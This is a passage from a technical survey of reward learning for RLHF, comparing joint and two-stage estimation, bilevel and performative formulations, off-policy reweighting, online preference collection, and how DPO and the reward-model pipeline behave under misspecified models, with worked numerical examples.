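The best weight for the supervised term was surprisingly small. Li and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 on the average demonstration loss, and the benchmark averages were 63.5%, 63.8% and 64.3%. The table reports the best of the three, chosen on the same benchmarks. Counting every observation once would require a weight of about 3.4 (208,000/61,000), which is 34,000 times the best value. If the code averages the loss over tokens instead of summing it, the gap is smaller but still at least a factor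 of 60, because responses have at most 512 tokens. The supervised term therefore seems to have helped as a mild safeguard, and the result gives little support to pooling the two datasets by size.

Neither dataset contains human feedback in the ordinary sense. Language models generated the UltraChat dialogues, and GPT-4 supplied the judgements in UltraFeedback.

Li and colleagues also tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Fitting demonstrations as well as comparisons raised average accuracy from 71.2% to 72.6%. All the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy fell by about one point in each of the two chat categories and barely changed in safety. Zeng and colleagues (2026), whose paper shares several authors with the original, reprint these figures and add that the rejected responses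 paired with the demonstrations came from the starting model. The reward model therefore learned to tell UltraChat text from the starting model's text, and the test doesn't measure what further rounds of alternating training would add.

The role of demonstrations is clearer in the experiments with simulated robots, where the demonstrations came from a skilled policy and the comparisons were between poor and mediocre behaviour. In the hopping task, for example, the demonstrations had an average return of about 3,560, while the preferred behaviour in the comparisons averaged 3,025. With 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 comparisons, AIHF outperformed the pipeline in all three tasks, even though AIHF started from a random policy and the pipeline started by imitating the demonstrations. The pipeline's reward model had no examples of skilled behaviour to learn from, so reinforcement learning did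 not improve on imitation.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that joint training may require much more computation, because updating the reward requires new responses from the policy. Their language-model tables compare final scores without holding the amount of computation equal. A developer with a fixed budget might do better by spending it on more reinforcement learning or more comparisons instead.

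### A set of rewards instead of one

Maximum likelihood returns a single best reward and relies on a model of how people choose. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues instead find all the rewards that are roughly consistent with the data. Under each of these rewards, the expert's behaviour must be nearly optimal, and the preferred behaviour in each comparison must score higher than the alternative or only slightly lower.

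Let $d_e(s,a)$ be the discounted share of steps in which the expert is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Let $\mu_0$ be the distribution of starting states and $P$ the probabilities of moving between states. Leaving out corrections for sampling error, a reward $r$ is acceptable if there are state values $v$ such that

$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)-\sum_{s,a}d_e(s,a)r(s,a)\le\varepsilon_g,$$

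and, for every comparison,

$$r(\text{rejected sequence})-r(\text{preferred sequence})\le\varepsilon_r.$$

The first condition makes $v$ at least the value of the best policy. The second then keeps the expert's value within $\varepsilon_g$ of that policy's. The third allows each comparison to contradict the reward by at most $\varepsilon_r$. All three are linear in $r$ and $v$, so the acceptable rewards form a convex set that standard software can search efficiently.

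The example with 80 demonstrations of A and 20 of B shows how this method differs from maximum likelihood. If A's reward is higher by $g$, an expert who gives B 20% of the time loses $0.2g$, so $g$ can be at most $5\varepsilon_g$. If B's reward is higher by $g$, the expert loses $0.8g$, so $g$ can be at most $1.25\varepsilon_g$. With $\varepsilon_g=0.1$, A's reward can be anywhere from 0.125 below B's to 0.5 above it. The ten comparisons include wins for both responses, so they only limit the gap to at most $\varepsilon_r$ in either direction. A split of 9 to 1 would give the same limits as 6 to 4. The method assumes no link function, but it ignores how often people chose each response when their choices conflict.

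A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the conditions, because it makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the acceptable reward that gives the expert the largest advantage over a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. If people also report how strongly they prefer one sequence over another, the method can require a minimum gap between their rewards, which excludes the zero reward.

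For any reward in the set based on demonstrations, the expert's shortfall is provably at most of order $B\sqrt{SA/N}$, plus $\varepsilon_g$ and a term for the finite length of the demonstrations. Here $N$ is the number of demonstrated sequences, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The shortfall is measured only against policies that visit each state and action at most $B$ times as often as the expert does. For a dataset of $n$ comparisons, with probability $1-\delta$ over the dataset, the chance that a new comparison violates the third condition is provably at most $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 1,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, this bound is about 4%.

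In simulations with ten states and two actions, the linear-programming method generally recovered the best behaviour more accurately than maximum likelihood did, and adding comparisons to the demonstrations improved it further. The comparison-only test favoured the linear-programming method because the simulated judges always preferred the sequence with the higher reward, which suits the linear conditions and violates the Bradley-Terry model. The theoretical guarantee is also weak in this setting because the demonstrations were only 20 steps long. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, the guarantee's term for finite length is at least 0.72.

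## What changes when the policy being trained generates the comparisons?

When people compare responses from the current policy, the reward influences its own training data. The reward determines the policy, the policy determines which responses people compare, and their choices determine the next reward. Most systems handle this loop by repeatedly collecting comparisons, fitting the reward as if the data were fixed, and improving the policy.

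Since 2023 several papers have instead treated the loop as one optimisation problem, in which changing the reward also changes the data used to score it. This is the third of the four ways joint estimation can differ from the two-stage pipeline. It gives a different answer from alternating between fitting the reward and training the policy, but not always a better one. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, alternating already leads to the true reward, and optimising the whole loop can lead away from it.

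### An objective that includes its own data

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, wrote the loop as a bilevel problem. Let $c$ be a person's choice between two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let $P_r(c)$ be the probability that the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r$ gives to that choice. The problem is

$$\max_r\;F(r)=\mathbb E_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_r}\,\mathbb E_{c}\big[\log P_r(c)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\pi_r=\arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi).$$

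The paper is about robots, so people compare sequences of movements. Its inner problem maximises expected reward without a KL penalty. The version above includes the penalty to match the notation of the earlier sections.

The reward appears in $F$ twice, once in the predicted probability and once in the distribution of the responses. The gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla F=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log P_r(c)\big]}_{\text{usual likelihood}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\log P_r(c)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_r(y_1\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_r(y_2\mid x)\big)\big]}_{\text{change in sampling}}.$$

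The first part improves the predictions on the current pairs. The second changes the reward so that the policy trained on it more often produces pairs whose outcomes the reward model predicts well. Systems that alternate between training the reward model and training the policy use only the first part, and Chakraborty and colleagues argue that leaving out the second makes these systems' objective incorrect.

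### Is the true reward the best solution?

A simple test of the new objective is to start at the true reward and see whether the gradient is zero. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is correct and people choose the first response of a pair with probability $p$. The expected log-likelihood for that pair is

$$-H(p)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,P_r).$$

Here $H(p)$ is the *entropy* of the choice, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. It equals $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for a coin flip and zero for a unanimous choice. The KL term measures how far the predicted choice probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero at the true reward.

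The expected log-likelihood is the negative of the sum of two terms: the average entropy of the true preference labels and the average KL divergence from the true label distribution to the one the candidate reward predicts. When the sampling distribution is fixed, the entropy term doesn't depend on the candidate reward, so the true reward maximises the expected likelihood. When the candidate reward also determines the policy that generates the comparisons, changing the reward can change the entropy term. The KL term still has zero gradient at the true reward, but the entropy term generally doesn't.

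Take a prompt with two responses, a uniform reference policy, and a true reward gap of $g^*$ in favour of the first. The policy for a candidate gap $g$ gives the first response with probability $q=\sigma(g/\beta)$. If we draw two responses independently, they differ with probability $2q(1-q)$. Otherwise they are identical, and the person's label is a coin flip. With $p=\sigma(g^*)$, the objective is

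$$F(g)=-\log2+2q(1-q)\big[p\,g-\log(1+e^g)+\log2\big],$$

and its derivative at the true gap is

$$F'(g^*)=\frac{2q(1-q)(1-2q)}{\beta}\,\big[\log2-H(p)\big].$$

This is zero only if the true gap is zero. For $g^*=1$ and $\beta=1$ it is −0.020, so a slightly smaller gap scores better than the true one. The score is highest at a gap of 0.80, where the policy gives the better response 69% of the time, compared with 73% at the true gap.

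The error is much larger with a weaker penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, the maximum is at a gap of 0.15. The model predicts that 54% of people prefer the first response, when 73% do. The policy gives that response 81% of the time instead of almost always, and its regret, including the penalty, is 0.14.

This happens because labels on pairs of identical responses are pure noise. A smaller gap makes the policy more varied, so it produces more pairs of different responses, whose labels are easier to predict. Discarding the identical pairs would fix this example, because only one kind of pair would remain. With three or more responses, however, the mix of pairs would still depend on the reward, and some pairs would be easier to predict than others. Adding the entropy of people's choices back into the objective would make the true reward a solution again, but estimating that entropy would require several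 judgements of the same pair or further assumptions.

Chakraborty and colleagues analyse how to optimise their objective but do not establish that the true reward maximises it. The later papers on algorithms for this problem use the same formulation, and their theorems also concern optimisation. One of them, *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024), writes the objective with the predicted probability of the choice instead of its logarithm. Taken literally, and apart from its sign, this version is not maximised by the true reward even with fixed data. If 73% of people prefer one response, the average predicted probability is highest when the model predicts 100% rather than 73%.

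### Retraining to a stable point

A theory of models that change their own data already exists outside RLHF. For example, a bank's predictions about borrowers affect who gets a loan and on what terms, which affects who repays. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that results from using it, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data it would produce, and it can differ from a stable model.

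Systems that alternate between fitting the reward and training the policy aim for a stable reward, meaning one that further rounds don't change. The optimal reward under the bilevel objective is the one that best predicts the comparisons generated by its own policy. In the two-response example, the true gap of 1 is stable because any policy that gives both responses some probability produces informative comparisons, so with unlimited data a single round of fitting recovers the true gap. The optimal gap at $\beta=1$ is 0.80, which understates people's actual preference but predicts its own policy's comparisons slightly better, with an average log-likelihood of −0.647 instead of −0.650 for the true gap.

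In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that a stable model can be far from optimal when its loss is measured on the data that results from deploying it, and they propose optimising that loss directly. This makes sense when the decision maker cares about the loss itself, as a bank may. In RLHF, the reward model's loss is only a means of learning what people like, so lowering it by changing which comparisons people are asked to make is no benefit in itself.

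With limited data and imperfect models, the effect of repeated retraining is less clear. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) note in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that it might eliminate overoptimisation, only delay it, or let it keep recurring in different forms.

### Why fresh comparisons can still help

If the reward model can't represent the true reward, the best fit depends on which responses people compare. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, but the reward model has a single feature, equal to 0, 1 and 2 for these responses, so it must make the gap between A and B equal to the gap between B and C. The reference policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $\beta=1$, and each round has unlimited comparisons.

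When the reference policy generates the responses being compared, the best-fitting gap is 1.33. The resulting policy produces A much less often and C much more often. Refitting to comparisons of that policy's responses raises the gap to 1.71, and further rounds raise it to 1.80 and then 1.82, where it settles. The fit moves towards the true gap of 2 between B and C because the policy now mostly produces those two responses.

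Regret, including the penalty, falls from 0.038 after the first fit to 0.014 after the second, then rises slightly to 0.016 at the stable point. Fresh comparisons help a good deal here, but the stable reward doesn't give the best policy this model could produce, because fitting choices weights errors differently from maximising the penalised objective.

### Reusing old comparisons

New human judgements are expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the old comparisons instead. If the initial policy $\pi_1$ generated the data and the current policy is $\pi_i$, each comparison gets the *importance weight*

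$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Each comparison is weighted by the probability of the current policy producing the pair, divided by the probability of the policy that generated it doing so. The probability of the human choice cancels in this ratio because people judge a given pair the same way whichever policy wrote it. Minimising the weighted loss then estimates the reward that would best fit comparisons between the current policy's responses, with no new labels or samples.

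After the first fit in the example, each comparison of B with C has a weight of 2.7 and each comparison of A with B has a weight of 0.19. With unlimited data, the weighted fit gives a gap of 1.71, the same as collecting new comparisons would give.

Ackermann and colleagues describe the standard pipeline as inconsistent, meaning that it can miss the best policy even with unlimited data and training. Their argument assumes that the reward class does not contain the true human reward. If it did, a reward model fit to the original responses would also be correct for the current responses, provided the original data identified all the relevant reward differences.

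Reweighting makes finite data less informative. If no weight exceeds $W$ and the loss is bounded, then with $n$ comparisons and a reward model of limited complexity, the weighted fit's excess loss on the current policy's responses is at most of order $W/\sqrt n$. If $W$ doubles, the same bound requires four times as many comparisons. The weights can be very large for text because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If the current policy makes every token 5% more likely than before, a comparison of two 50-token responses gets a weight of about 130. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 shrinks the large ones but introduces some bias.

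The exact correction would also require a new reward model after every policy update, so in practice the method retrains it only after a fixed number of updates. The method beat PPO with a fixed reward model, DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on chatbot answers. Ackermann and colleagues don't claim that it always converges to the best policy, and in the example above it doesn't.

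### Differentiating through the policy

Optimising the whole loop requires the sampling part of the gradient, which depends on how the best policy changes with the reward. There are three main approaches.

PARL uses *implicit differentiation*. At the best policy, the gradient of expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is zero. If the reward's parameters $\nu$ change slightly, $\theta$ must move so that it stays zero. Writing $V(\nu,\theta)$ for the expected reward and $\theta^*(\nu)$ for the best parameters, this gives

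$$\nabla_\nu\theta^*(\nu)=-\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta V\big)^{-1}.$$

The algorithm takes several policy-gradient steps for the current reward, plugs the resulting policy into this formula as if it were the best one, and then updates the reward. The matrix $\nabla^2_\theta V$, called the *Hessian*, has one row and one column for every policy parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. The Hessian must also be invertible for the formula to apply.

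*Penalty methods* avoid the Hessian. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, treat the reward and the policy as separate variables and charge for the policy's shortfall under the current reward. In the present notation, one of their two penalties gives

$$\max_{r,\pi}\;F(r,\pi)-\lambda\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')-J_r(\pi)\Big].$$

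The bracket is zero when $\pi$ is optimal for $r$ and positive otherwise. To keep the shortfall below $\delta$, the weight $\lambda$ must be of order $1/\delta$, and the number of training steps grows in proportion to $\lambda$.

In a related method, Gaur and colleagues train one policy on the current reward and another on the same reward plus a small multiple $\sigma$ of the upper objective. They compute the average gradient of the reward under each policy, and the difference divided by $\sigma$ approximates the missing part of the gradient. A smaller $\sigma$ improves the approximation but magnifies the sampling noise.

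The third approach uses the closed-form policy. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) adds an entropy bonus to the inner problem, which gives its solution an exponential form. For single responses with a KL penalty, this leads to the same formula for $\nabla\log\pi_r$ as in the joint fit to demonstrations and comparisons. The formula needs only samples from the policy and the reward's gradient, $\nabla r$. In tasks with many steps, discounted sums of reward gradients along the sampled sequences replace $\nabla r$.

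A neural network may not be able to represent the exponential solution exactly. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) extends the method to that case and to continuous states and actions. Its gradient is then approximate, but the error disappears when the policy class is rich enough.

### What the convergence guarantees measure

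These papers state their results in terms of an accuracy $\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon$ doesn't always mean the same thing.

| Result | Cost | What $\varepsilon$ measures | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL, Chakraborty and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon$ reward updates | Average squared gradient of $F$ | Exact gradients and Hessians, unique best policy |
| Closed-form gradient, Yang and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$ samples | Average squared gradient of $F$ | Finite states and actions |
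| Penalty method, Gaur and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$ samples | Squared gap between $F$ and its maximum | Small gradients occur only near the maximum |
| Approximate closed-form gradient, Saxena and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples | Average squared gradient of $F$, apart from approximation errors | Inner problem well behaved near its solution |

PARL's rate is usually written as $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of reward updates. PARL calls this sample complexity, but the proof assumes exact gradients, so it does not establish how many comparisons are needed to estimate them.

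The two results with the exponent −7/2 bound different quantities. For Yang and colleagues, halving the length of the gradient cuts $\varepsilon$ to a quarter and so takes 128 times as many samples. For Gaur and colleagues, 128 times as many samples halves the distance from the best value of the objective, which is a stronger result. Their *gradient domination* assumption makes this possible by ruling out places where the gradient is small but the objective is poor. Their bound also includes errors that more samples don't remove, which come from the limits of the neural networks.

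Under the order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ result, published in July 2026, halving the gradient takes only 16 times as many samples. The result improves on a 2025 penalty method, which Saxena and colleagues list at $\varepsilon^{-3}$, and does not require that method's gradient condition on the upper objective. However, it guarantees only that the gradient becomes small.

"Samples" mostly means steps in a simulated environment. With Gaur and colleagues' settings, only about $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ of the $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$ total samples are comparisons, ignoring logarithms. For Saxena and colleagues, both counts are of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$. In every row, the guarantee is for $F$, not the true reward. In the two-response example at $\beta=0.1$, an algorithm that met any of these guarantees perfectly could still return a gap of 0.15 instead of 1.

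### Robots and video games

Chakraborty and colleagues tested PARL on simulated control tasks, including walking, opening a door and pressing a button. Simulated teachers compared sequences using the true reward, with some random mistakes and short-sighted judgements. PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods and performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. In the door task, it learned to open the door within 500,000 steps, while PEBBLE, a leading method that alternates between learning the reward and training the policy, got stuck. Policies were scored by their true return, so the higher scores reflect better performance on these tasks.

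Yang and colleagues compared their algorithm, SoBiRL, with other methods on Atari games and simulated robots. Each method that learned a reward collected 3,000 pairs of sequences. The table shows the average true return over five runs for two games and two robots.

| Method | BeamRider | Seaquest | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBiRL | 8,460 | 747 | 2,996 | 2,812 |
| Penalty method, Shen and colleagues | 6,798 | 651 | 2,258 | 2,799 |
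| Taking turns, Christiano and colleagues | 6,125 | 562 | 2,389 | 2,456 |
| Training on the true reward | 9,780 | 891 | 4,552 | 2,208 |

SoBiRL outperformed the alternating method on all six tasks in the study, though its BeamRider results varied a lot between runs. Its reward model was much worse at predicting the true preferences. On BeamRider, its accuracy was about 54%, barely better than chance, compared with about 85% for the alternating method.

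Yang and colleagues attribute this to the sampling part of the gradient, which they interpret as exploring for rewards that lead to better policies. Accuracy would also be low if that part pulled the reward away from the truth, as it does in the two-response example. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and accuracy may also fall because a better policy produces pairs that are harder to tell apart. Whatever the cause, a reward that predicts only 54% of choices correctly isn't a usable estimate of what people want, even if training on it works well.

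### Updating language models as choices arrive

Experiments with language models have mostly kept the ordinary likelihood and changed how often the data is refreshed. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a larger reward model in place of people to provide preferences on 1,000 prompts per round. Fitting each new reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was most reliable, since policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes.

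A larger test came from Google DeepMind in March 2026. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 choices, one per prompt. They compared four schedules:

- *Offline*: the starting model writes all the responses, then the reward model and the policy train once each.
- *Periodic*: every 25,600 choices, the latest policy writes new responses, and both models retrain from scratch on all the data so far.
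- *Online*: both models update after every 64 choices.
- *Information-directed*: the same as online, but an ensemble of 100 small networks estimates doubt about the reward. From 16 responses to each prompt, the system picks the pair on whose outcome the networks disagree most.

All three alternatives beat offline training by a wide margin. The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the result of offline training with 200,000. This improvement comes partly from choosing informative pairs, so it overstates the effect of frequent updating alone. The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency at a million choices, but that estimate extends fitted curves far beyond the data.

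Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for every response. They also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, and the best version was only somewhat better than offline training. Their successful system updates the reward model and the policy almost together, but it fits the reward model by ordinary likelihood and never differentiates through the sampling.

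The choices in this experiment came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. People's choices may not follow it, so the gain with human labellers could differ.

Another way to keep the reward model up to date is to use the policy's internal activity. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (January 2026), Huang, Xia and colleagues built a reward model called R2M that takes as input the policy's *hidden states*, the numerical vectors the network computes while processing a text. At each training step, they pair the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treat the higher-scoring one as preferred, and update a small part of R2M on these pairs, without new human labels.

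R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.4% to 34.5% with RLOO as the optimiser and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On Reddit summaries, a smaller model's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise cut the AlpacaEval win rate to 25.4%, so the states must carry useful information. Updating only the reward model's final layer, without the hidden states, gave 31.0%.

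R2M's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons rose from 69.2% to 78.6% after it trained on pairs it had labeled itself, although such training could have reinforced its existing errors. The original reward model scored 72.3%. Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute the improvement to the information in the hidden states. Under this design, however, two policies that write the same response to the same prompt can receive different scores, so R2M no longer estimates a fixed function of the prompt and response, and the formula for the best policy no longer applies directly.

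## What happens when the reward model or the policy model is too limited?

A reward model and a policy model can each represent only some functions, and the true reward or the best policy may not be among them. If only the policy model is too limited, the two-stage pipeline does at least as well as the direct method, given unlimited comparisons. If only the reward model is too limited, the direct method does at least as well as the pipeline. If both models are too limited, either method can do better. With limited data, the pipeline can also have an advantage because a reward is often simpler to learn than the policy that maximises it.

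### Four cases with unlimited data

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two routes by their value on the penalised objective, so regret includes the penalty in all its results. It assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that both routes solve their optimisation problems exactly. A target is *realizable* if the model class contains it. Otherwise, the class is *misspecified*.

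| True reward realizable? | Best policy realizable? | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both routes find the best policy |
| Yes | No | The pipeline finds the best policy in the class; DPO does as well or worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; the pipeline does as well or worse |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes match; otherwise either can win |

A small example shows how each route fails. Responses A and B have a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy is uniform, $\beta=0.1$, and people compare all three pairs equally often. The policy model has one adjustable number, $u$:

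$$\pi_u(A,B,C)=\frac{(e^u,\;e^{-u},\;1)}{e^u+e^{-u}+1}.$$

Making A more likely relative to C makes B less likely relative to C by the same factor. The best policy would split its answers almost evenly between A and B, but this model can make A and B equally likely only by giving A, B and C a probability of one third each.

If the reward model is unrestricted, the pipeline learns the true rewards and then selects the best available $u$, which is 10 (or −10, by symmetry). The policy gives A almost every time and C about once in 22,000 times. Its regret is 0.07.

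DPO looks for the policy that best predicts people's choices, which in this class is $u=0$. That policy is uniform and performs poorly, with a regret of 0.29. People prefer A to C 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Starting from $u=0$, raising $u$ improves the prediction for A versus C but worsens the prediction for B versus C by as much. People are also evenly split between A and B, which again favours $u=0$.

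In the reverse case, the policy is unrestricted, but the reward model must place C's reward halfway between A's and B's. The best-fitting reward is then the same for all three responses. With no reward differences to optimize, the pipeline's second stage returns the reference policy, which has a regret of 0.29. DPO fits the choices exactly and finds the best policy.

### When both models are too limited

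If the reward and policy classes match, the pipeline and DPO return the same policy by the earlier equivalence. If one class contains the other, the method with the larger class doesn't always do better. Shi and colleagues construct a case where the reward model can represent only one function, which wrongly ranks A above B. With $\beta=0.1$, the resulting policy gives C 24% of the time, while DPO, which searches a richer class, gives it 33% of the time. The pipeline scores higher on the penalised objective by luck, with 0.73 against DPO's 0.67.

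In the opposite example, the reward model is more flexible than the policy model and learns a reward of 2 for A and B instead of 1. The policy model requires $u\ge10$. The exaggerated reward leads the pipeline to $u\approx20$, while DPO stops at 10, which happens to be the best value. This example proves that the order can reverse, but the difference in the objective is only about 0.000005, so it isn't evidence that the reversal matters much.

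The pipeline returns the best available policy for its fitted reward, and DPO does the same for its implied reward. The better policy therefore comes from the reward that better guides policy improvement, which isn't always the one that predicts choices best. Shi and colleagues show that, when the policy class can represent the optimal policy for every candidate reward, the ideal training signal for the reward is the squared error in the reward gap between two responses, averaged over pairs of responses from the current policy. Maximum likelihood instead measures errors in choice probabilities on the pairs in the dataset.

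### Can fresh comparisons make up for a limited model?

In online DPO, people compare responses from the current policy, so it measures errors on the responses that policy tends to produce. Shi and colleagues give an example in which this does better than both the pipeline and ordinary DPO. The rewards of A, B and C are 24, 12 and 0, $\beta=1$, and $u$ must lie between −2 and 2. The reward model has the same restrictions as the policy's implied reward, so the pipeline and DPO give the same result. With comparisons from the uniform reference policy, that result is $u=0.76$ and the policy (0.59, 0.13, 0.28). Raising $u$ further would favour A, the best response, but would also increase the predicted probability that people prefer C to B, when nearly everyone prefers B.

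As the policy moves towards A, it generates B less often, and the comparisons of B with C lose influence. Online DPO ends at $u=2$, with the policy (0.87, 0.02, 0.12), and raises the penalised objective from 15.6 to 20.3. The gain comes from the fresh data, because a pipeline that refitted its reward to the same comparisons would get the same result.

Fresh comparisons don't always help. Suppose A and B both have a reward of 12 and C has 0, with the same limits on $u$ and an unrestricted reward model. The pipeline chooses $u=2$ or $u=-2$ and scores 9.9, while both ordinary and online DPO stay at $u=0$ and score 8.0. If the policy moves towards A, the comparisons of A with C push it further that way. But it also wrongly predicts that people prefer A to B and C to B, and correcting those errors pushes it back more strongly, so it returns to $u=0$.

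Shi and colleagues prove this for PILAF, a sampling method designed to make online DPO follow the penalised objective. PILAF draws a pair with probability proportional to $\pi(y)\pi(y')/\sigma'(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))$, where $\hat r$ is the implied reward and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. Dividing by the slope gives extra weight to pairs whose implied rewards differ widely, because the likelihood would otherwise respond weakly to errors in their reward gap. With this sampling, the gradient of online DPO is close to that of the penalised objective if the implied reward gaps are nearly right. A policy model that is too limited may be unable to get them nearly right, in which case the approximation fails.

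### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe the same problem geometrically. List the rewards of all prompts and responses as the coordinates of a point. The implied rewards of a limited policy model then form a surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, and the true reward usually lies off the surface. With unlimited data, DPO finds the point on the surface that minimises

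$$\sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{x,y,y'}\,\|\,p^{r}_{x,y,y'}\big).$$

Here $p^*$ is the true choice probability for a pair, $p^r$ is the one predicted by the implied reward $r$, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times people compared the pair. If the true reward is on the surface, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which errors DPO makes.

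Their example uses the one-number policy model above, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, so B is the best response. The table shows the calculation for $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy.

| Method and data | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons of A with C | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
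| DPO, nearly all comparisons of A with B | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Pipeline with an unrestricted reward model | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 2.42 |

When people mostly compare A with C, DPO learns that A is better than C. Its policy model can express this only by making B, the best response, less likely than C. As a result, the policy's expected reward falls below its level before training. Scarce data and poor coverage don't cause this, because the comparisons are unlimited and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

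The pipeline avoids this outcome as long as its reward model can represent the true reward and the comparisons link all three responses.

### Extra variables that absorb the misfit

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number $\delta(x,y)$ to the implied reward of each response, so the total can match the true reward even when the policy model can't. Without a restriction, these numbers could explain all the choices and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

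$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\big]=0,$$

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters, evaluated at the reference policy.

The restriction comes from the pipeline's behavior under a strong penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference. Only part of the reward then affects which way the policy moves, and two rewards that differ by a $\delta$ satisfying the equation lead to approximately the same policy. The extra numbers can therefore fit the part of the reward that doesn't affect the policy, while the policy's parameters fit the rest.

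In the example, the equation requires $\delta$ to be the same for A and B. The preference for B over A must therefore come from $u$, while $\delta$ accounts for both beating C. The fit is exact regardless of which pairs are most common, and gives $u=-0.5/\beta$. At $\beta=10$ this is −0.050, close to the pipeline's −0.053. At $\beta=1$ it is −0.5, half the pipeline's −1.0. The theorem behind AuxDPO likewise applies only when $\beta$ is large enough.

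For a language model, AuxDPO uses two extra numbers $\delta$ per comparison and replaces the exact restriction on them with a penalty computed on small batches, which weakens the link to the theory. A large model has far more parameters than a batch has responses, so the gradients of different responses are probably linearly independent. The exact restriction would then force every $\delta$ in the batch to zero. The penalty allows $\delta$ to be non-zero by permitting some violation of the restriction.

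Even so, it improved on DPO in the experiments. Gopalan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Training data | Starting model | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback comparisons | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| Correct and incorrect MMLU-Pro answers | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |

Training the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 8%, while training it with AuxDPO raised its accuracy by 18%, both relative to the starting model's accuracy. Accuracy here is how often the model gave the better of two responses a higher score.

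If limited capacity causes DPO's errors, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change. Gopalan and colleagues tested this by training only part of each network, with 20 random seeds, and report a clear advantage for AuxDPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter. They didn't run the two-stage pipeline, so the experiments don't test the theory's prediction that AuxDPO comes close to the pipeline's policy.

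### Why a token-by-token policy has a harder target

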